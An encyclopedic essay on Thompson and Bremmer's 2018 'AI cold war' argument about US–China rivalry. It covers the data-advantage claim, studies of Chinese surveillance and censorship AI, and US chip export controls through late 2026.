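# Thompson and Bremmer's 2018 warning of an AI cold war between the United States and China

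## What the article argued and where its ideas came from

"The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All" is an article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer in the American technology magazine *Wired*, dated 23 October 2018. Thompson was then the magazine's editor in chief. Bremmer, a political scientist, is president of Eurasia Group, a New York firm that advises clients on political risk. Thompson and Bremmer warned that the United States and China were sliding into an AI cold war, a lasting, security-driven rivalry over artificial intelligence that resembled the US–Soviet one, and that it would strengthen authoritarian governments. The phrase has since entered academic and policy writing, which He and Heeks (2025) reviewed in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*. The account below is based on published descriptions of the article and quotations from it, not on its full text.

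Thompson had already written a book about the original Cold War, *The Hawk and the Dove* (2009), which follows two American officials, Paul Nitze and George Kennan. Nitze thought the best way to avoid a nuclear war was to prepare to win one, while Kennan wanted to contain the Soviet Union and wait for it to collapse from within.

### The setting in 2018

Most AI systems of the period learned from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build one, a developer needs data (the examples), algorithms (the procedures that adjust the system until its outputs fit the examples) and compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips). A country can have plenty of one of these and little of another.

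China was in roughly that position in July 2017, when its State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, translated the plan and commented on it within two weeks. (Paul Triolo worked for Eurasia Group, Bremmer's firm.) They noted that Chinese companies with large stores of data were well placed in fields such as face and voice recognition. But the State Council conceded in the plan that China was far behind in chips for machine learning and had produced no major original results.

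Commentators read the plan differently. Rogier Creemers compared it to a child's Christmas list, with few ideas about how to get the presents other than spending money. He thought it mainly addressed domestic issues: the healthcare costs of an ageing population, city transport, and the conduct of civil servants. Elsa Kania drew attention to the passages on monitoring threats to public order and on sharing advances between civilian and military users. Thompson and Bremmer treated the plan as the start of the new rivalry.

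Relations between the two governments were getting worse for other reasons. The US National Security Strategy of 2017 had called China a "strategic competitor". From July 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because it said China was acquiring American technology unfairly, and China responded with its own tariffs. The trade dispute was therefore already largely about technology when the article appeared.

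### The argument

The published accounts yield six premises and a conclusion. The numbering is not Thompson and Bremmer's.

1. Data drives AI. In an excerpt in Democracy Digest's *Artificial intelligence*, Thompson and Bremmer ask the reader to think of how much Facebook collects from its users and how that material powers the company's algorithms. They also borrow a line from *The Economist*, that China is the Saudi Arabia of data.

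2. China has more data and freer use of it. The excerpt gives China about three times as many mobile phone users as the United States, and has them spending nearly 50 times as much through mobile payments. Tencent's app WeChat combines what Americans do on Facebook, on Twitter and at their online bank, so one firm sees much more of a person's life. For the point about freer use, the plainest statement is one that Bremmer made earlier, in Carnegie Council's *Top Risks and Ethical Decisions 2018 with Eurasia Group's Ian Bremmer* (2018): China's lead in data came from the scale of state intrusion into people's lives as well as from the size of the population.

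3. Chinese firms are tied more closely to the state. According to the passage in Democracy Digest, Communist Party committees inside companies had expanded under Xi Jinping, and in November 2017 the government named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the voice-recognition company iFlytek as the first members of an "AI National Team". Thompson and Bremmer took this as a bargain. The companies would invest, and the government would see to it that their breakthroughs found a market in China and beyond.

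4. Rivalry separates the two technology sectors. A passage in NextDraft's *AI, AI, Oh…*, a newsletter item from the same month, has the two countries retreating into "competitive isolation, like players across a Go board". The usual name for the deliberate form of this is decoupling, the reduction of trade, investment, research and staff links between two economies.

5. Third countries, meaning every country other than these two, get drawn in. New America's *What Will Really Determine the Winner of the U.S.-China Rivalry Over A.I.?* (2019) summarises the forecast: countries would have to lock themselves into either Chinese or American technology, which would leave two closed spheres. Each sphere would be a technology bloc, a group of countries that relies on one power's chips, networks, software and standards and is largely cut off from the other's. Thompson and Bremmer thought the result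 would look "uncomfortably close to the arms and security pacts that defined the Cold War", in a line that He and Heeks quote.

6. A lasting split helps "techno-authoritarianism", roughly, authoritarian rule by means of digital surveillance and control. He and Heeks quote this too: a permanent cleavage "will only give techno-authoritarianism more room to grow".

The article concludes that the United States should draw closer to China in technology. According to He and Heeks, Thompson and Bremmer wanted to replace the cold war rhetoric with concrete US–China cooperation on AI rules and standards. Two months later, in CUNY TV's *Will The Next World War Be Fought In Cyberspace?* (2019), taped on 20 December 2018, Thompson called for a "technology embrace" with China to prevent a new cold war.

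Thompson described what an embrace between the two countries might involve in Voices in AI's *Episode 77*, a podcast interview in which he discussed the article. The countries would build their "tech stacks", the layers of hardware and software that applications run on, closer together. They would share research and let people go back and forth, and the big American companies would do more work in China within limits they set according to their own values. Thompson also said the US government should make AI a national priority, as China had, and should open data sets to researchers. He wanted the US military to work on AI as much as possible, though he would keep a human in any decision to kill. It is hard to know how far two countries could share research while each puts AI into its weapons as fast as it can, and Thompson did not resolve this in the interview.

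The first three premises combine what people now call the data advantage with a claim about the state's hold over companies. Together they give a reason to expect an authoritarian country to do well at AI. On their own, they would also support a hawkish policy of slowing China down. The last three turn the argument towards engagement because they make isolation part of the danger. So somebody could accept everything in the article about China's strengths and still reject its advice if they doubted that contact restrains an authoritarian government.

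Thompson offered his preference for integration as a "general view", and he told Voices in AI that one could argue the opposite, that only a tough line would change the course of Chinese technology. He also raised an objection he had heard from people who thought the whole worry misplaced. They argued that a state that picks winners will do it badly, that talented people want to live in the United States, and that the American model will win in the end. Thompson found this one of the most interesting arguments against his position. He agreed that democracies had done better over the last couple of hundred years, but he thought the recent record of China and Singapore was less comforting. He also said that the rise of technology had coincided with a decline in democracy, and that he did not know whether one had caused the other.

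Thompson and Bremmer gave different accounts of how Chinese AI would strengthen authoritarian rule elsewhere, and both matter for premise 6. Thompson pointed to exports, mentioning Zimbabwe, which had bought Chinese surveillance technology, and Venezuela, where Chinese engineers were helping to build a national identity card with elements of a social credit system, which scores citizens on their conduct. In the Carnegie Council interview, Bremmer said he was not sure that China would promote authoritarianism, but he expected it to show by example that authoritarianism "works more effectively", and he thought many people around the world would find that compelling.

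A split into blocs would directly affect Chinese exports, since a government that can buy only from Chinese suppliers will buy Chinese surveillance systems, and perhaps Chinese advice on how to use them. It is much less clear that a split would weaken the influence of China's example. If China grows rich and stable under digital control, other governments will notice whatever software their phones run, and closer ties with American firms might even help China prosper. The case for embracing China is therefore considerably stronger on Thompson's account, in which digital control spreads through exports, than on Bremmer's, in which it spreads by example.

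### The forerunner of January 2018

Bremmer had been using the Cold War comparison since the start of the year. Eurasia Group publishes a list of the top political risks each January, and number three for 2018 was a "global tech cold war". Bremmer and Kupchan (2018) described three fault lines in that entry, *Risk 3*, dated 2 January.

One was the race between the two countries' technology giants for breakthroughs in AI, supercomputing and other technologies that require heavy investment. The winner might dominate the coming decades. Bremmer and his colleague Cliff Kupchan thought the race was close. The United States had the best talent, but China was training many more technologists and would keep investing in its own research and hardware. The US government also had less control over its leading companies than the Chinese government had over Chinese ones.

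Bremmer and Kupchan also described a contest between American and Chinese suppliers for markets in other countries, including those in Africa, India, Brazil and even Europe. The suppliers were selling infrastructure such as cables and cloud storage, consumer goods such as smartphones, and security equipment for governments. Bremmer and Kupchan gave most weight to the security equipment. They argued that when two governments link up on cybersecurity, the buyer comes to depend on the seller's technology for a long time, which creates a political tie much as arms sales used to. China had benefited from its low prices and from the distrust of the United States that followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The quality of its products had been a weakness but was improving by 2018. By then, however, Europeans and others had begun to worry about the security of doing business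 with Beijing.

The last was fragmentation of what they called the tech commons. More than 700 million Chinese internet users were behind the Great Firewall, the state's system for filtering foreign sites. China, Russia and others were passing strict cybersecurity laws, considering barriers to the flow of data across borders and trying to depend less on Western hardware and software. The United States was becoming stricter about foreign investment in its technology firms, and Europe was wary of American surveillance. Bremmer and Kupchan expected companies to become near-monopolies inside their own spheres, which would reduce competition and efficiency. They also expected security to suffer, since a purely domestic antivirus industry would find it harder to stop a global computer virus.

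Ten days later Bremmer explained to the Carnegie Council why he saw a cold war only in technology. China was only a regional military power, and the two economies were so entangled in trade that each country would hurt itself by hitting the other. In technology, the two countries' systems were already separating, so one side's gain could be the other's loss. He would not predict a winner, but said the outcome depended on what kind of problem AI turned out to be. If it was like the Manhattan Project, with computing power and people concentrated on one goal, China would win because it could commit the most resources. If it was more like the search for an answer to climate change, with many dead ends, he would back the Americans, who were better at "creative destruction". He also said the Cold War analogy was flawed because the technologies of the US–Soviet contest had belonged to the military-industrial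 complex, and AI so far did not.

The October article differs from the January report, in which Bremmer and Kupchan wrote about risks to global markets in a single year and called the contest the world's biggest fight over economic power. Their cold war included supercomputers, networks, phones and cables as well as AI. In their account, talent, money and control over companies decided the race; the comparison of phone users and mobile payments appears only in the article. Authoritarian rule was in the background, mainly in a remark that the AI revolution empowers hierarchical organisations to control and sift information. Bremmer and Kupchan ended by forecasting that technology would reshape the economic and political order but in a messier way, while Thompson and Bremmer ended with advice to the United States. Premise 5 is the idea most clearly carried over from the report, since its comparison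 with Cold War security pacts is close to the report's point about arms deals.

### The origin and spread of the term

He and Heeks trace the term "AI cold war" to the *Wired* article. That article pointed back to an essay on the dangers of AI that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, published in *The Atlantic* in May 2018. The essay led to an AI summit at the White House, and by midsummer, Thompson and Bremmer wrote, talk of a new cold war arms race over AI was already pervasive in the American media.

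Bryson and Malikova (2021) offer a rival account in a footnote to *Is There an AI Cold War?*, suggesting that the term, or at least its wide use, may be due to Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor and former head of Google China. Lee was objecting to the metaphor. In the 2019 passage they quote, he calls an AI arms race a grave mistake and compares AI to the spread of electricity instead of to nuclear weapons. He and Heeks have better evidence for the origin of the exact words, because Lee's passage is later than the *Wired* article and does not contain the phrase. Lee may still have helped to spread the idea. He and Heeks also searched only scholarly databases, which would not necessarily show whether a journalist had used the words before October 2018.

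In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (2024), an earlier version of their study, Heeks and He counted 12 sources in Google Scholar that contained the term for 2019 and 24 for 2023. The later version has 32 for 2024. These numbers are small, and writing about AI of every kind grew over the same years, so the rise does not show that the phrase became more common relative to competing terms. The counts also leave out most uses of the term, which are in non-scholarly documents. He and Heeks describe the number of these documents as massive, too many for them to search systematically.

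In their view, the choice of words has consequences. The terms "AI race" and "AI competition" describe two countries trying to outdo each other, while calling the rivalry a cold war is an act of securitisation, which means presenting the other country as a threat to national security grave enough to justify exceptional measures. Thompson and Bremmer had used the phrase in a headline to argue against such a conflict (*Wired* also ran the piece as "The AI Cold War That Could Doom Us All"), but later users did not always share that purpose. In a speech summarised in GZERO Media's *The next great game* (2021), Bremmer himself rejected the idea that the United States and China were locked in a new cold war.

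## Whether authoritarian states have an advantage in AI

Thompson and Bremmer argued that China had the advantages of more data and closer ties between its leading companies and the state. In the passage that Democracy Digest reproduces, they add that authoritarian states generally have both advantages over democratic ones. This broader claim requires authoritarian rule itself to contribute to these advantages. If China has more data only because it has more people, then India, a democracy, has much the same advantage.

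### Where the figures came from

Kai-Fu Lee and Paul Triolo had made the same comparison of phone users and mobile payments ten months before the *Wired* article, in a white paper of 6 December 2017. Lee's Beijing venture-capital firm, Sinovation Ventures, published the paper with Bremmer's Eurasia Group. Two days later GZERO Media (2017), which Eurasia Group owns, repeated both figures along with a third, that China placed ten times as many online food orders as the United States.

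China's threefold lead in phone users was originally a lead in active internet-connected devices, according to Quartz, which reported that Lee and Triolo took the figure from the Chinese research firm QuestMobile. One person can own several such devices. Quartz also put the number of Chinese internet users at 800 million. The United States had about 325 million people at the time, so even if every American was online, China had roughly two and a half times as many internet users.

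The payments figure is more misleading. Quartz reported that Chinese consumers were expected to spend about $8 trillion through their phones in 2017, roughly 50 times the American total. But Americans mostly paid by card, and card companies keep electronic records too, so the gap in recorded purchases must have been far smaller. A company like Tencent did, however, have a person's payments and conversations in one place.

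In passages quoted in Axios' *New paper*, Lee and Triolo concluded from these numbers that China's advantage in data "will be insurmountable by other countries". They argued that a very good scientist with a lot of data will beat a brilliant one with little. They conceded that China was behind in engineering talent and in the hardware for robots and self-driving cars.

### What the data was good for

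The claim is based on a feedback loop. A company with many users records a lot of behaviour and trains its system on the records. The product improves and attracts more users, who generate more records, so a small early lead can grow into a large one.

This works for some products, but it can fail for three reasons. First, the data has to be relevant to the task. Records of food orders help to predict food orders but are no use for reading X-rays. Second, the gains shrink as data accumulates. For a simple statistical estimate such as an average, the sampling error falls with the square root of the number of observations, so three times the data cuts the error by about 42 per cent, and cutting it by the same proportion again takes nine times the original data. Third, the loop belongs to a company rather than a country, so Alibaba's records don't help Baidu unless Alibaba shares them.

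*The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that neither the United States nor China had a general advantage in data, and that the two could only be compared by sector, application or company. China was strong in e-commerce, where apps such as WeChat recorded unusually detailed behaviour. American companies had more varied data because they had users in many more countries. They also had more of the records that businesses keep about their own operations. The US military had sensors all over the world, but much of what they collected was in separate systems or in unusable form. The Chinese government also had trouble combining data sets. Imbrie and colleagues thought that policies to make data usable might matter more than how much data a country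 had.

Even someone who grants China the lead in data has to decide how much it counts. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, built an index from four things that drive AI development and measured each country's share of the world total. Ding gave every driver equal weight. Averaging the indicators for each one gives these shares:

| Driver | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8% | 46.2% |
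| Data | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial AI sector | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Overall score | 17 | 33 |

Ding calculated that data would have to be more than four times as important as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States. The shares in the table give a multiple of about 5.2. Ding acknowledged that the index is rough, and it measures data only by the number of mobile users, which assumes that more users means more useful data. It still weakens Lee and Triolo's argument, because China scores half the American total even with a measure of data that favours it.

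Ding also doubted that Chinese companies would continue to use data more freely. In January 2018 the government issued a national standard on personal information, which one expert judged to be stricter than the European Union's data protection law. Companies and officials were arguing openly over whether privacy or AI should come first. The case for an authoritarian advantage is strongest where the data comes from the police.

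### Faces and the police

Chinese police forces film the streets and hire companies to process the footage. The companies can then train their systems on images that no private firm could gather for itself. One contract with a city police force in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether this access also leads to more products for ordinary customers, such as shops that want to track people through their stores. It might not, since engineers working on a police contract cannot work on anything else. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them against nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

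Any police contract brings money, prestige and connections as well as data. To isolate the effect of the data, Beraja and colleagues split firms that had won police contracts into two groups, based on whether the prefecture (the level of government below the province) that awarded the first contract had more or fewer surveillance cameras per head than the median. They then counted the software each firm registered with the government before and after that contract.

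Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts produced about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-poor ones, an increase of 20.2 per cent on the level before the contract. Based on the standard error, the likely range is roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. They also produced 2.9 more products for government, up 51.9 per cent, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work. The two groups had developed similarly before the contracts, and the result held when Beraja and colleagues counted only major releases or left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai.

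This is good evidence that police data helps, though the measures are indirect. Beraja and colleagues inferred a firm's access to data from the number of cameras, without observing what the police handed over. They counted products but could not see profits. They also compared Chinese firms only with one another, which does not measure how far China is ahead of the United States. David Yang, one of the three researchers, compares the countries in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, saying that facial-recognition firms flourished in countries like China, with weak privacy protection, and languished in the United States and Europe.

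The same economists, with Andrew Kao, then studied political control itself in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). They collected 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate was higher, around 0.35 to 0.38, when they used only the part of unrest that could be predicted from local weather, which helps rule out some other local trend as the cause of both the unrest and the purchases.

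It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce protest, because police buy the most AI where unrest is worst. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest followed weather that tends to bring people onto the streets in places with different amounts of police AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter. Where police had also bought cameras, the reduction was at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect.

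The protest result is the weakest in the paper. The reduction of a quarter is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level in the basic version, and at the 5 per cent level once the calculation allows for population. Counting protests from news reports is also risky in a country that censors the news. Beraja and colleagues answer that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that protests, demands and threats all show a similar pattern.

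The effect on companies is clearer. Firms that won a first police contract after a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, a rise of 48.6 per cent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. So in this one industry, repression encouraged innovation, and innovation probably made repression more effective. That is close to what Thompson and Bremmer feared. But Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

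### Speech under censorship

People can change what they write more easily than they can change their faces for a camera. Eddie Yang, a political scientist (not the David Yang of the facial-recognition studies), has argued that this creates an "authoritarian data problem". Citizens who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a system trained on their posts learns little about what they think.

Yang tested the idea on censorship software. Farrell (2023) reports in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political-sensitivity model used by a Chinese social media company. The main finding, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), was that the more censorship and repression there had already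 been, the less accurate the AI was. The drop was larger in a crisis, when people start to say what they mean and the censors most need the software. Giving the AI more censored posts barely helped, but giving it uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped significantly.

Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, thinks the problem persists. His *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) describes a system in which AI scans posts and human reviewers judge the ambiguous ones. The system can act quickly. After a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life in September 2025, one WeChat user reported that a joke to a colleague about "immortality" disappeared from the user's phone and never arrived. New puns and euphemisms are harder to catch. Law has less faith than Farrell in foreign data because the coded slang of Weibo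 differs from political talk on Twitter. Both views could be right if foreign data improves the software but does not fix it.

The weakness may not last. Yang ran the experiment before Chinese companies had strong language models, and a model trained on a lot of uncensored Chinese text may be much better at interpreting puns.

The problem also affects democracies. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) describe how repressive governments train their censorship tools on speech from democracies, while developers in democracies train models on text that censors and propagandists have shaped. The journal that published the essay wrote in its summary that autocracies "have the advantage". Yang (2024) gives an example in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*. Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, against 1.3 million in the Chinese-language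 Wikipedia, which China bans. Asked why Mao Zedong was a great leader, ChatGPT praised him more in Chinese than in English.

Censorship makes censorship software worse and slants the Chinese-language data available for training models. Neither effect would stop a Chinese company from building a model good at programming or mathematics.

### Language models and the shift to compute

In 2018 the best-known commercial uses of AI were recognising faces and speech and predicting what people would click on or buy. Since then language models have become the centre of the industry, and they learn from different material, namely web pages, books and computer code. A developer breaks this text into tokens (words or parts of words) and trains the model to predict the next one.

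Payment records add very little to this. Each record lists an amount, a time, a buyer and a seller. A billion of them can help a bank spot fraud, but they contain no explanations, arguments or code. Private WeChat conversations would at least be text, but much of it is small talk, and a model trained on them might repeat somebody's secrets to a stranger. Most of the useful material is on the open web, where American and Chinese developers can both get it.

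A Chinese model that is now history gives an idea of the quantities. The company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model used about 37 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which it stores what it has learned, for each token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. So the total was about

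6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 260 years to do the job, and 2,000 of them about seven weeks.

The formula also shows why compute became the tighter limit. It multiplies parameters by tokens, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs a hundred times the compute. Any number of companies can train on the same text, which costs almost nothing to copy, but a chip in use by one company is unavailable to others. Developers have also learned to use compute to produce data. They have models attempt mathematical and programming problems, then train them on the answers that a computer can confirm are right. Imbrie and colleagues had noticed an early case in AlphaZero, a system from Google-owned DeepMind that learned board games entirely by playing against itself.

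The advantage that Lee and Triolo called "insurmountable" was in data, which turned out to be easier to obtain than chips. Data still matters, because good text is limited and somebody has to select and clean it. But that shortage affects both countries, while the shortage of chips was mainly China's. By Ding's figures, China had 4 per cent of world semiconductor production in 2015 and the United States had 50 per cent, and none of the ten leading Chinese chip-makers specialised in graphics processors, the kind best suited to training. In 2020 Imbrie and colleagues found that Chinese AI chips had succeeded mostly at running finished models, and that developers still relied mainly on processors from the American company Nvidia for training.

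### Companies and the state

The other advantage Thompson and Bremmer described was the bond between Chinese companies and their government. Their main example was the "AI National Team". According to Ding, the science ministry gave each of the team's four companies a field in which to build a national platform: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and voice for iFlytek. Ding thought the endorsement might help Baidu work with car manufacturers and Tencent obtain hospital data, but might also discourage competitors.

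The government was partly endorsing work already under way. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that the big technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets. The ministry's choice was also a poor guide to who would do best, since DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, was not on the team.

The state had other means of influence. Ding counted more than 35 technology companies with Communist Party committees and described a proposal for officials to take 1 per cent stakes with a board seat. Local governments and state-owned companies had put over $1 billion into start-ups through investment funds, although none of the 911 funds had yet successfully exited an investment.

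A government with this much power over companies can also damage them. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, from listing its shares, shortly after Ma had criticised them in public. In 2021 they fined Alibaba, Ma's other company and a member of the national team, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Action against technology firms continued into 2022. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues write that the authorities detained Ma for months, and that the risk of expropriation could outweigh the loop between repression and innovation. They also suggest that a government which needs AI for political control has a reason to protect the firms that supply it. If so, it would be more likely to protect makers of surveillance systems than payments companies, which held most of the data in Thompson and Bremmer's example.

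American companies have meanwhile moved closer to their own government. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after employees protested. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The relationship with Anthropic then broke down. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two conflicting rulings. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional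 retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

A democratic government can therefore punish an AI company that refuses its terms, and may face no consequences for doing so. Anthropic could at least argue its case in open court and win part of it, whereas Alibaba announced that it accepted its fine.

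## Chip controls since 2022 and the separation of the two AI industries

Thompson and Bremmer expected the American and Chinese technology sectors to retreat into isolation. By December 2026 the two AI industries had largely separated in advanced chips and partly in commercial services, though they still shared researchers and published models. The main cause was a series of US export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users.

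Thompson and Bremmer were right that the American and Chinese AI industries would move apart. But the split came over compute, not the consumer data they emphasised, and the US government caused it deliberately.

### Why the United States chose chips

Advanced chips are easier to control than data because a developer needs thousands of them and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Almost every factory in this chain uses some American equipment or software. The US government uses its "foreign direct product" rules to claim authority over goods made abroad with such technology, so a chip that has never been in the United States can still need an American licence to go to China.

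The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, used this power on 7 October 2022. It required licences to export the best AI chips to China, and would normally refuse to grant them. It also restricted exports of the machinery that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping those factories without permission. Without the limits on machinery, a ban on finished chips might have worked only until China could copy them.

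BIS required a licence for chips that met two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, which matters because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips.

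### How the rules changed

Nvidia made two chips that it could sell to China without a licence, keeping their processing power but slowing the connection between chips. The A800 was an A100 with that connection cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also began to measure the score per square millimetre of chip, to stop companies from selling several small chips instead of one large one. The revision covered companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated, and added licence requirements for more than 40 other countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under a new lower limit of 2,400 but had fast memory, making it better at running finished models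 than at training new ones.

| Nvidia chip | Score | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | No licence needed until the 2023 revision |
| H800 | about 15,800 | No licence needed until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025; licences granted from August 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
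| B200 | about 36,000 | Licence normally refused |

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China remained barred. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful unpublished models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US allies had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the regulations, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

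Policy on the H20 reversed even faster. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

Trump then allowed the H200, whose score is nearly seven times the H20's. Since 15 January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. Oddly, a Chinese company could apply on these terms for chips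 to use in China, but BIS would still normally refuse it chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries was still in force. Some exporters had doubted this because the Diffusion Rule had moved the restriction to a different part of the regulations. But BIS also told data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga objected at a July hearing that this let Chinese companies keep advanced Blackwell chips (the generation after the H200) that they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

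None of these rules stopped remote access, which means using chips in a data centre over a network without owning or importing them. BIS (2026) announced a rule restricting it in mid-November, which took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster explain, the exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the operator takes on such customers later. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get a licence.

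"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. At the speeds assumed earlier for DeepSeek-V3, that many chips could train the model in a little over four months, but they could not train a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The same 760 chips would need about 52 years to do that. The threshold therefore allows ordinary commercial work and modest training runs.

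The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted from there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt. BIS formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule at the same time, but selecting countries by diversion risk moves it partway back towards worldwide licensing.

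The controls have not tightened steadily. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of making them a bargaining chip. He pointed out that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its main restricted list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne reported that the department had held off on listing DeepSeek and over 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

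### What Nvidia sold

The H200 licences produced little trade at first. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance according to AsiaOne's sources, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal".

Sales then rose, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. But according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts in November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and that its forecast included no such sales.

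If all the licensed sales were of H200s at around $30,000 each, China received about 80,000 chips, about 40 times as many as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. These sales made up about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. China and Hong Kong had accounted for about 26 per cent of revenue in the financial year before the first controls, though that figure includes chips for video games and other uses.

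### China's restrictions

Beijing had its own reasons to limit the trade. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In September they told large technology firms to stop ordering another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The companies were more eager to buy American chips than their government was to let them, because each purchase took an order away from Huawei or another Chinese supplier.

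Chinese suppliers could not yet fill the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Chinese factories have to use older equipment, which makes fine circuits more slowly and with more defects. They are also short of the fast memory that AI chips require.

China could retaliate by restricting exports of materials. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths. It suspended the October measures for a year after Trump and Xi agreed a truce.

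In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI technology itself. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list, banning the export of 14 and restricting the other 26, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would bar companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of AI agents that serve defence and critical infrastructure.

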